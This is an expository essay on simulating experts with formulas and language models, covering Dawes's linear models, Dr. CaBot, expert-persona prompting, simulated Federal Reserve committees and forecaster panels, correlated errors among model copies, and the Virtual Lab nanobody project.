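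*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes the one published case Dawes knew of in which experts outperformed formulas fitted to their own judgments. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas 72%. The officers were skilled and bankruptcy was fairly predictable, which might explain the result. But when Goldberg put the financial figures on a more suitable scale and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were modeled on. Comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was more accurate than either the officers or the formulas, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

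### What the expert contributes

If the fitted formulas succeed because they capture an expert's wisdom, then the expert's weights ought to beat weights chosen some other way. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, checked this by building 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several tasks. They kept only the direction of each weight, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every piece of evidence the same weight. These are the correlations with the truth:

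| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

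Random weights did about as well as the fitted ones, and equal weights did better in every row. So the formulas gained little or nothing from how the judges weighed the evidence. Most of the benefit came from applying some sensible rule consistently.

The fourth row comes from Dawes's own department, and its figure for the judges is unreliable. It covers only 23 students, all accepted by the admissions committee, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the committee recognised hopeless applicants. The pattern is the same in the other rows, where the judges had no part in selecting the cases they judged.

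Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining that information. He cited a study of Hodgkin's disease by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

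A simulation trained on those doctors' verdicts would have copied the worthless part of their work. The doctors were skilled at seeing the features, and a system could have used that skill without agreeing with their verdict on any patient. The choice of training data matters for any simulated expert, because builders often have little besides conclusions to train on.

Language models may lack the consistency that made the formulas accurate, and those that stood in for computer security experts were often inconsistent. A simulation can therefore remove the expert's fluctuations in judgement but add new ones. Most experts also don't leave a record like the one Goldberg used, which had hundreds of judgements on cases described by the same 11 numbers.

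### Copying a chess player's mistakes

Chess makes it easy to test separately whether a copy plays like a given player and whether it plays well. Game records list every move the player made, and chess programs far stronger than any human can grade each one. Dawes mentions chess as another field where expertise lies in knowing what to look at, since grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker experts do. A copy could go wrong by overlooking moves the player would consider or by choosing badly among them.

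A hypothetical club chess player faces 100 positions, each with one good move and one tempting bad one. In 90 of them, she understands the position but still plays the bad move 20% of the time. In the other 10, she has a mistaken belief, such as that a certain sacrifice always works, and plays the bad move 80% of the time. On average, she finds 72 good moves in the first group and 2 in the second, for a total of 74.

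Three copies of her would do as follows:

| How the copy chooses | Same move as the player | Good moves |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in the proportions she does | 68% | 74% |
| Always her usual move | 80% | 90% |
| Predicts every slip as well | 100% | 74% |

A language model that picks words at random according to their probabilities works like the first copy. Reducing the randomness gives something like the second, which resembles the player more closely and plays better, for the same reason that Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists he studied. Making the copy even more like her then makes it play worse, because to match her remaining moves it has to learn when she makes mistakes, perhaps when she is short of time, and make the same mistakes.

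The second copy makes mistakes only in the 10 positions where she holds the mistaken belief. It gets all 10 wrong, whereas she would get 2 right by accident. Someone who consulted it would get better moves overall than from her, but worse ones in those positions.

The numbers are invented, and many of a real player's mistakes fall somewhere between a slip and a settled belief. But a builder can run the same check on a copy of a real player by reporting how often the copy matches the player's move and how often the copy's move is good, with separate figures for positions the player usually gets wrong. For most other experts, nothing grades answers as reliably as a chess program grades moves.

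### Dr. CaBot

Medicine comes closer than most fields, because doctors eventually learn the diagnosis in many difficult cases. In 1900 Richard Cabot, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, made case conferences a formal part of medical teaching at Harvard. An expert who usually wasn't involved in the patient's care receives a description of the case, reasons aloud through the possible diagnoses and settles on one. The patient's doctors then reveal the correct diagnosis. *The New England Journal of Medicine* has published these conferences since 1923.

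Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, collected all 7,102 conferences published between October 1923 and February 2025. They used them to build a set of ten tests for AI models and an AI discussant, Dr. CaBot. It imitates the kind of expert who speaks at the conferences, not Cabot himself. It runs on o3, a language model from OpenAI, and builds a discussion in four steps:

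1. It searches more than 6,000 past conferences for the two whose patients most resemble the new one. Normally these are recent cases, but a user can choose an earlier decade.
2. It gives o3 the experts' discussions of those two cases, with instructions to reproduce their style.
3. The model searches about 1.6 million summaries of papers from leading medical journals, up to 25 times.
4. It writes its own discussion of the new patient. For a video version, it also writes slides and a script, which a synthetic voice reads.

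The researchers worked hard to make the script sound like a real discussion. They discouraged bullet points and closing summaries, because published discussions don't have them, and told the model to include "uh" and "um".

Physicians found CaBot's written case discussions convincing. Five of them compared its discussion of a case with the published expert's and tried to tell which was which. They were wrong in 46 of 62 trials, which covered 27 recent cases. In 44 trials they also rated the discussions, and on average they preferred CaBot's for overall quality, reasoning, citations and how engaging it was for learners.

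The 46 errors are evidence that the imitation was imperfect, because the physicians would have been wrong only about 31 times if the two kinds of discussion had been indistinguishable. They could evidently tell the discussions apart but usually mistook the AI's for the human expert's, and they would have been right 74% of the time if they had reversed every guess. One called a human expert's discussion "crazy verbose" and said it would be a shock if a physician had written it. As with the model of Dennett, the copy matched readers' idea of the expert more closely than the expert did.

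CaBot's best-known diagnostic scores come from tests of o3 on its own. On 377 conferences published since 2015, o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases and among its top ten in 84%. In an earlier study, 20 physicians with access to online search managed 24% and 45% on a similar set of cases. Those physicians were general internists, however, and the experts who speak at the conferences do much better. Buckley and colleagues compared o3 with these experts on 5,673 cases, decade by decade:

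| Decade | Expert at the conference | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 62% | 74% |
| 1970s | 82% | 85% |
| 2000s–2010s | 86% | 87% |

For recent decades, the model and the experts are equally accurate. The model's lead on 1940s cases is probably due in part to what medicine has learned since. CaBot can write in the style of that decade, but it diagnoses with a modern model, and a faithful copy of a 1940s physician would be right less often. Some of the old cases and their answers may also have been in o3's training data. The researchers found similar accuracy on cases too recent to have been included, so memorisation is less of a concern for the overall scores.

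In a test on 72 cases of undiagnosed disease, CaBot's score depended on what counted as a match. It matched the broad disease category of the working diagnosis in 50 cases, named the specific diagnosis in 46, and ranked it first in 35. The letter about the patient already mentioned the diagnosis in 46 of the 72 cases. CaBot matched the category in 40 of those (87%), but in only 10 of the 26 cases where the letter didn't mention it (38%). A working diagnosis is also only what doctors currently believe, so agreement with it partly measures how closely CaBot's answers resemble theirs.

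CaBot first appeared in the journal on October 8, 2025, beside a discussion by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician famous for his diagnostic skill. Caruso reports in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that CaBot reasoned differently from Dhaliwal but reached a comparable diagnosis. The difference would count against CaBot as a copy of his reasoning, though it didn't change the answer. The editors noted that nobody had checked CaBot's discussion for correctness and that they had left in any factual errors for readers to see.

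The system's makers don't consider it ready for treating patients. The conferences favour rare diseases and unusual cases, and someone has already selected and ordered the facts, which is much of a doctor's work. When o3 saw only the first event in a patient's history, its suggestions included the right diagnosis 27% of the time. It also did worse with images. Given only the pictures and tables from a conference, it put the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases. On picture-only quiz questions, it identified 76% of skin conditions but 55% of the conditions shown in X-rays and other scans.

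### How much the imitation adds

CaBot adds two things to o3, the experts' discussions and the literature search. CaBot scored 81% on the text tests, and plain o3 scored 76%. On one of those tests, finding the paper that supports a medical claim, CaBot scored 54% and o3 scored 27%. The literature search obviously helps with that test, so it may account for much of the five-point difference overall. These scores give no evidence that imitating experts made the diagnoses more accurate.

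To find out, researchers would have to run o3 with only the literature search, and then with only the two example discussions. Imitation might help a little, because an expert's discussion of a similar patient can suggest a diagnosis as well as a style. CaBot's two examples come from similar cases, so they could suggest both.

Buckley and colleagues attribute the result to the underlying model. GPT-3.5, an early model, solved 44% of the conferences, and o3 solved 84% without any extra medical training. They argue that larger models and more time spent reasoning have improved medical AI more than specialist training or elaborate prompts. As with Dawes's random weights, a copy outperformed experts, but most of its success came from something other than a faithful account of how those experts judge.

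CaBot's imitation serves its main purpose, which is teaching. Students learn from seeing a diagnosis argued step by step, which a bare list of ten diseases wouldn't show them. The risk is that readers will trust the diagnosis more than the same model's plain answer because it sounds like an expert's.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

The simplest way to have a model imitate an expert is to tell it something like "You are an expert mathematician," which many users do in the hope of better answers. In an early test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) put 2,410 factual questions to models from four families and found that such roles did not improve accuracy. Picking the best role for each question afterwards would have raised the scores considerably, but with enough roles to try, one of them is likely to give the right answer by luck.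 The researchers' methods for predicting the best role often did no better than choosing at random.

Later results conflict. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert roles reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 71.6% to 68.0%, or to 66.3% with a longer description of the expert. In one example, a small model, Mistral 7B, had to give the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one falls short. In the role of a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine rolls that fall short.

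Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, got a different result with a family of models called Qwen3. On a corrected version of the same exam, being told to answer as an expert in the subject made almost no difference to the smallest model but helped the larger ones:

| Model | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 81.0% |
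| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 85.2% |

Their explanation is that a role helps only if the model has a correct idea of the expert and the field. When they gave the smallest model a fuller description of the expert, its loss in anatomy shrank from 9% to 4% but didn't disappear. A description of an anatomist contains little anatomy. Scores also changed for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as when writing the role in Khmer cut Llama 3 8B's score from 53.9% to 24.9%.

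The largest reported gains come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step. Across 20 models and seven tests, accuracy rose by as much as 44 percentage points. Gemma 3 12B gained that much on a set of algebra problems, scoring 23.2% when told only to think step by step and 67.3% when told to do so as an expert.

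The problems had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. Yet the same model scored 86.2% on another set of school mathematics problems without being given a role, so it is more likely that the marking program misread its answers than that the model was guessing at algebra. The program took the first text that fitted the expected form, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a prompt that changes the layout of a reply can change the score even when the mathematics is the same.

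In the same study, expert roles also lowered some models' scores. On a test of elementary science and common sense, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.4% when asked directly and 51.4% when asked to answer as an expert thinking step by step. With the same change, GPT-4o slipped from 96.6% to 95.0%, while GPT-4.1 rose from 79.4% to 94.4%, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and counted only statistically reliable differences, which gives a better idea of the usual effect. An expert role helped or made no reliable difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. For Llama 3.1 70B, a role matched to the question improved results on 37% of tasks and harmed none. For Gemma 2 27B, a very specialised role harmed results on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved.

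What expert roles change more dependably is the manner of an answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Another language model, which couldn't see which prompt had produced each answer, scored the answers out of five:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
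|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Detailed role chosen for the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The expert answers seemed deeper but were harder to follow and no more accurate. When the role was detailed, they were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. This was somewhat useful when people wanted advice, especially about medicine or psychology, where the detailed roles also scored higher for safety. For questions that asked for an explanation, the plain model scored best overall.

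Hu and colleagues found a similar division. Expert roles improved models' writing, extraction of information and answers about science, tasks on which the judge, another language model, gave higher scores for a suitable format. The roles made models worse at coding and mathematics. Models trained to reason at length did better with roles in some subjects, but which role they received hardly mattered, so the benefit seems to have come from the longer prompt.

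All of these tests used types of expert rather than named people. A prompt for a named person usually adds a birthplace, a temperament and a way of speaking, which are irrelevant to most questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested the effect of such details by giving models personas that consisted only of a name or a favourite colour. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Instructions to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest models. A simulated Darwin might therefore do worse at arithmetic than the model it runs on, for reasons unrelated to the real Darwin's weaknesses.

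Hu and colleagues address this by training a model to adopt an expert role only when the role improves the answer. Users can do something similar by asking the underlying model each question with and without the persona. Given the gardener's 88 and 37 snapdragons, a good general model without the persona would identify Mendel's three-to-one ratio.

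## Simulated panels and officials in decision-making

For some decisions, a simulation should repeat the mistakes of the person it simulates. When an intelligence analyst asks how a foreign president will respond to sanctions, the correct answer is whatever the president will do, even if it is unwise. Here, unlike in most uses, a simulation that is faithful to the person is also correct. If the president habitually underestimates opponents, a good simulation will underestimate them too.

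The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main American foreign intelligence service, has a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Teams at the agency combine spies' reports with public information to write profiles that help predict what a leader will do, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put the chatbot into use, but gave no figures on how often the virtual leaders were right.

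Conversation is an awkward format for this work because it can hide the source of a claim. In an earlier interview about the agency's use of AI (Fortune, 2024), Mulchandani stressed that analysts need to know for certain where information comes from. A virtual president's reply might rest on a spy's report, a campaign speech or patterns a language model learned about presidents in general, all expressed in the same first-person voice. Leaders also bluff, and a simulation trained mainly on a president's speeches would tend to predict that the president will carry out every threat.

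The Washington Times (2025) reports that Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, expects AI agents to help officers with much of their work while a human stays involved. That human needs a way to tell good predictions from bad ones. Before each real decision, the agency could record the virtual leader's prediction alongside those of its analysts and of an ordinary model given the same profile. The results of any such test are presumably secret.

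### A simulated Federal Reserve

Simulations of central bankers are easier to check because central bankers announce their decisions on a schedule. In the United States, the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) set the main interest rate of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, about eight times a year. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates these meetings, with the language model GPT-4o playing every member.

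Each simulated member receives a biography, the economic data available at the time, and the rate and statement from the previous meeting. Members first form a private view of the right rate. They then discuss the economy in one round and the rate in another, the chair proposes a rate, and everyone votes. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the system on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026 and compared its rates with the Fed's. The errors below are in percentage points, and the Fed usually moves its rate by 0.25:

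| Method | Average error, all meetings | Right direction, all meetings | Average error when the Fed moved | Right direction when the Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.083 | 90.8% | 0.128 | 91.9% |
| Same private views, combined by a voting formula | 0.075 | 93.1% | 0.136 | 90.5% |
| Always predicting no change | 0.126 | 66.1% | 0.370 | 0% |

The system started each meeting from the Fed's actual rate, so its rate could never drift far from the Fed's. Even so, it did much better than the simple rule at the 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate.

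The discussion did not improve this accuracy. When Kazinnik and Sinclair left it out and combined the private views, the average error was 0.080 instead of 0.083. The discussion did produce agreement. Dissent rose by about 40% when they removed the round on the economy or the chair's opening remarks, while accuracy stayed the same. So a consensus that simulated advisers reach through discussion is no extra evidence that they are right.

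GPT-4o's training data also covered most of these meetings. When asked directly, the model could state what the Fed did at 97.2% of them. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation wasn't relying on this memory, because its average error was about the same before the model's knowledge cutoff (0.082) as after it (0.091), and nine of its ten largest errors were for meetings the model could recall correctly. In March 2020, for example, the simulation put the rate at 0.78%, when the Fed had cut it to about 0.13%.

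But the system is also least useful for the recent meetings. Between September 2023 and June 2026, nearly the same period as the time since the cutoff, the Fed met 23 times and cut rates six times, once by half a point. Predicting no change at every meeting would have produced an average error of 0.076 points and the right direction 17 times. The simulated committee's average error was 0.087 points, and it got the direction right 18 times.

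In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair also recorded forecasts for upcoming meetings. They predicted a rate cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held its rate both times. A corrected version of the system gets both meetings right, but it was finished after the first forecasts were recorded, and its results for these two meetings are retrospective. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system on meetings from 2023 and 2024. It was right 93.75% of the time, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings, but 16 meetings are too few to say much about how it would do in the next two years.

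Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated twelve individual committee members to study how decisions would change under different circumstances; so many personalities are hardly needed for a rate forecast alone. In one experiment, the president demanded a rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair gave in, the other members outvoted the chair and the rate didn't change. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' own preferences shifted and the rate fell by about 0.1 points. In another experiment, with unemployment rising and inflation not falling, they replaced four of the twelve members with past officials. After four meetings, the rate was 1.68 points higher with four who favoured high rates than with four who favoured low ones.

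The 218 meetings can't confirm these results because they test only the committee's final rate under ordinary conditions. The simulation can get several members' views wrong and still produce the right rate if the errors cancel out. Language models playing people also tend to defer to others' opinions more than the people themselves do, so the shift of a tenth may be due more to GPT-4o than to how the Fed's members behave.

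The results also depend on how the system represents its members, so officials relying on different versions of the study would have received quite different advice. Kevin Warsh, whom the president nominated in January 2026 to chair the Fed, had criticised loose monetary policy for years but recently argued for cuts. In earlier drafts, the simulated Warsh sided with the members who wanted cuts. In the July 2026 version, which gave him a fuller persona, he favoured holding the rate. The committee's response to an oil shock also shrank by a factor of about ten between versions.

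### Forecasters and finance chiefs

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so researchers can measure how accurate a simulated forecaster is as well as how closely it matches the real one. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) simulated the members of a long-running American panel whose forecasts central banks and researchers use. They gave GPT-4o mini a forecaster's name, education, job and employer, the latest economic data, and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model predicted the same quantities as the panel, such as inflation and unemployment, for quarters from 1999 to 2023, with a further check on 2024.

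The simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the human ones, especially for later quarters, but their accuracy depended on the real panel's past forecasts. Leaving those out reduced accuracy the most. Leaving out the economic data also made the forecasts considerably worse, and leaving out the personal details made them slightly worse. Hansen and colleagues think the past forecasts contain knowledge that isn't in the statistics, such as private insights and intuition, which would mean that a simulated panel needs the real one to keep forecasting.

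Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), two researchers at the Bank of Italy, tested the personas more directly in *Prompting for Policy*. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economic experts and had it answer the European Central Bank (ECB) survey of forecasters as each expert for 50 quarters. Every prompt also included current economic figures and the ECB's latest press release. For comparison, they ran the same prompt 100 times per quarter without a persona. The average error with personas differed from the average error without them by 0.01 percentage points, well within what chance would produce.

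The simulated and human panels were about equally accurate, including in the six surveys held after the model's training ended. But the personas hardly disagreed. For most quantities, at least half of them typically gave the same number. In many cases, the standard deviation of their forecasts was about a tenth of the human panel's or less, so an official reading the survey would get a false impression of certainty.

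These results might suggest that language models can forecast the economy unaided. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, tested that by asking GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, for a forecast of American inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They also had it "forecast" earlier months, with an instruction to ignore anything that happened later. The table compares its estimates of inflation in the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland:

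| Forecasts | Squared error, as a multiple of Cleveland's | Wrong about whether inflation would rise or fall |
|---|---|---|
| Past months before the cutoff | 2.2 | 24% |
| Past months after the cutoff | 12.8 | 67% |
| Live | 7.3 | 54% |

The multiples exaggerate the decline, because Cleveland's errors shrank as inflation stabilized. The model's squared error was nearly the same in the first two periods, at 0.217 and 0.230. Its mistakes about direction and its May 2021 forecast of inflation a year later are clearer evidence that it had done well earlier because the outcomes were in its training data. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the ten years before that forecast, yet 17.5% of the model's answers were 8.6%, close to the actual figure of 8.53%.

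GPT-4 Turbo also had no internet access and received no current data, whereas the forecasters at the Bank of Italy ran on current figures and kept most of their accuracy after the cutoff. Much of the failure may therefore come from outdated information. Adding search results made GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts change more, but did not reliably make them more accurate.

Executives' expectations are a better test of whether a persona can capture one individual. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of named companies and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 that the real executives gave between 2002 and 2025. The individual answers have never been public, so the model can't have memorised them. Graham and colleagues wanted to match what the executives said, whether or not the executives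 were right.

For executives answering for the first time, the model was given their company and job but no earlier answers, and its ratings varied only 26% as much as the real ones. When the prompt included up to twelve of the executive's earlier ratings, the figure was 90%. Some of that variation was copied, since the prompt instructed the model to treat the earlier ratings as a strong guide. But the model's answers still helped predict the new rating after the researchers accounted for the executive's previous one. The model needed a record of the person's own judgements to simulate much more than a typical finance chief.

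### Language models as economists

Officials also consult economists about what policy to adopt, and often there is no outcome to check the advice against. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026), two economists at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, used other economists' answers as the standard for judging AI models. They took 885 statements about economics that a research centre had put to panels of leading academics since 2011. The 179 experts had given 45,983 responses, mostly on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Gürdal and Torul gave the same statements to fifteen models from five companies and instructed them to answer as an expert academic economist, give a reason and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

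The models chose the experts' most common answer between 45.2% (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. Individual experts chose it 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. This measures agreement with the profession's prevailing view, so if most of the panel was wrong about a policy, a model scored higher for giving the same wrong answer.

Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models depend on precedent, meaning debates that economists had already settled in the models' training text. The models matched the panel less often on recent statements, but the decline nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much the experts disagreed. That finding is partly built into the test, because the most common answer is hard for anyone to match when only 40% of experts choose it.

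Their comparison of statements from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff avoids some of this difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were about a fifth of a step further from the panel's on statements published just after its training ended than on earlier ones, which suggests it may have been relying on remembered debates. Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear change. Because these are only two old models and their results differ, the evidence doesn't settle whether current models reason about new questions or look for similar old ones.

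The confidence ratings were a poor guide to which answers to trust. Models rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and experts rated theirs at 5.8. Grok 4.1, which matched the panel least often, averaged 8.4. For 12 of the 15 models, confidence was not reliably related to how clearly the model's own reasons favored one answer. Yet 13 models did better than the experts on the usual measure of calibration, which compares confidence with the share of matching answers. The experts were at a disadvantage on this measure because an expert who confidently rejects the majority view counts as overconfident, even if the majority later turns out to be wrong.

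The models' ideology is harder to describe. On the same statements, most agreed somewhat more often with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, known for favouring free markets, than with those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Among the five leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest lean, about two percentage points. But when Gürdal and Torul analysed the reasons the models gave, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Daron Acemoglu of MIT than to John Cochrane of Hoover on the questions that divide the two economists.

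The second result relies on opinions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for simulated versions of Acemoglu and Cochrane, and the study doesn't establish how well these match the two men's real opinions. The first result comes from real votes, so it is the better guide to how a model will lean.

### How much ten copies are worth

An official can try to reduce these errors by consulting a panel of simulated economists and averaging their estimates. This helps when the economists make different mistakes, because one's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it can't remove a mistake they all make.

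Suppose each adviser's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter, and any two advisers' errors have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average of *n* judgements, add up the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of ρσ², then divide by *n*²:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/*n*. With ten advisers and a correlation of 0.6, it is:

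σ²[0.6 + 0.4/10] = 0.64σ²

Since 1/0.64 is about 1.6, those ten advisers are worth about 1.6 independent ones. If one adviser's inflation forecast typically misses by 1 percentage point, the average of ten independent advisers misses by about 0.3, but the average of these ten misses by 0.8. Adding more copies barely helps:

| Number of advisers | Worth if errors are unrelated | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
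|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.67 |

Simulated experts that run on one model are likely to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same text, and a persona changes only the instructions. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero in the long run. If the model consistently underestimates inflation, the average estimate from a thousand copies will be too low by the same amount.

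The Bank of Italy study allows a rough estimate of ρ. For inflation in the following year, the personas' median forecast typically missed by 0.95 percentage points, while the standard deviation among the personas was only 0.04. Nearly all of the error was therefore common to all of them. Treating the median's miss as the shared part of the error gives:

ρ ≈ 0.95² ÷ (0.95² + 0.04²) = 0.998

So for this purpose, 2,368 simulated economists were as useful as one. The human panel was only slightly more useful than one forecaster, since its median missed by 1.00 and its standard deviation was 0.24, which makes ρ about 0.94. Shocks such as the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 surprised nearly everyone, and no choice of panel would have averaged out the resulting error. These shared errors explain how the two panels could be equally accurate although one was far more varied.

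Human experts are more independent of each other than AI models are on questions of judgement. In the Boğaziçi data, two experts gave the same answer 39.1% of the time and two models 69.4%. On the statements that divided the experts most, the figures were 31.2% and 61.0%. Consulting models from different companies added little independence, since they agreed 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.8% for models from the same company.

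Pairs of models agreed on 69.4% of statements. Agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors, since two good advisers will often both be right, but this rate is too high for that to be the whole explanation. On average, the models chose the panel's favourite answer 58% of the time. If they did so independently, two models would both choose the favourite on 33.6% of statements and both miss it on 17.6%. Even if they always picked the same alternative when both missed, they would agree on only 51.2% of statements. The higher actual rate means that the models tended to depart from the panel on the same questions. Some of those departures may have been correct, and some questions are hard for everyone, but an official who hears the same unusual view from five models shouldn't count it as five independent opinions.

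Asking one simulated expert the same question several times doesn't help much either. Graham and colleagues asked their simulated executives each question three times, and only about 4% of the variation in the answers came from differences between the repeats. Averaging the three answers can remove only that small part of the variation.

### The Virtual Lab

The best argument for simulated panels comes from biology. Swanson, Wu and colleagues describe a research team of language-model agents in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025). One agent led the team as principal investigator, others played scientists with specialities such as immunology and machine learning, and another played a critic who looked for faults. A human researcher set the agenda and gave general feedback while the agents held team meetings and worked on individual tasks.

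The team had to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that would attach to new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies. To choose the changes, they devised a procedure that combined a language model trained on protein sequences, a program that predicts how proteins fit together, and another that calculates how tightly they bind. This produced 92 designs, which the human researchers made and tested. Two of them bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus's spike protein.

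Unlike the forecasters and economists, these agents produced designs that a laboratory could test, so they can be judged on results rather than on whether they sounded like immunologists. The project also suited a panel with imperfect judgement, because testing 92 designs together is cheap enough that two successes can justify testing them all.

The panel may have been more useful than a single adviser partly because of the protein programs. These programs learned from protein data or apply physical calculations, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a chat model. Including them therefore lowers ρ, which can't be done by renaming a copy of the chat model "immunologist".

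The roles may still have helped organise the work. Telling the model to act as a critic makes it look for faults it would otherwise miss, and using separate specialists makes it consider a problem from several sides before choosing a plan. A checklist might do the same without any characters. The simulated Fed's discussions and the Bank of Italy's personas did not improve accuracy, but those systems only had to produce a number. Designing a nanobody takes a long series of decisions, and one overlooked fault can ruin everything that follows.

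Two successful nanobodies can't show which part of the system was responsible. A fair test would give the same model the same programs, number of meetings and instructions to criticise its work, but no roles, and compare the share of designs that succeed in each version. With about 2% of designs succeeding, each version would need roughly a thousand designs to show reliably that the roles had doubled the rate.

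## Why people believe simulated experts, and who answers for the advice

A laboratory could test which of the Virtual Lab's 92 nanobodies worked. Most people who consult a simulated expert can't run such a test, so they go by how the advice reads and whose name is on it, and both can mislead. Physicians usually mistook Dr. CaBot's case discussions for a human expert's. In a group of people, most of whom hadn't heard of Daniel Dennett, one reply from an AI copy of him was thought to sound like a real philosopher, but experts on Dennett thought it sounded nothing like him.

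Trusting an adviser more does not by itself make the advice more useful. Suppose a simulated adviser is right on 70 questions out of 100, and a gardener follows 60% of its answers without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. If she instead follows 80% because the adviser has a famous name, she follows 20 more answers, of which 14 are right and 6 are wrong. If her own judgement would have been right on 16 of those 20 questions, the extra trust has made her worse off. To choose better which answers to follow, she needs some sign that appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

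### What makes advice convincing

People rely more on a language model's answers when it explains them, whether the answers are correct or incorrect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Simulated experts tend to write at length, and models given the detailed roles that Xiao and colleagues tested did so without becoming more accurate.

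The first-person voice itself affects whether people believe an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, most of them with answers from an invented AI search engine. When an answer opened with a first-person admission of doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been chance. People may respond as readily to a confident first-person voice, but the experiment didn't test that.

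The evidence on how labels affect trust in advice is mixed. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical advice and changed only its stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought AI was involved than when they thought a physician had written it.

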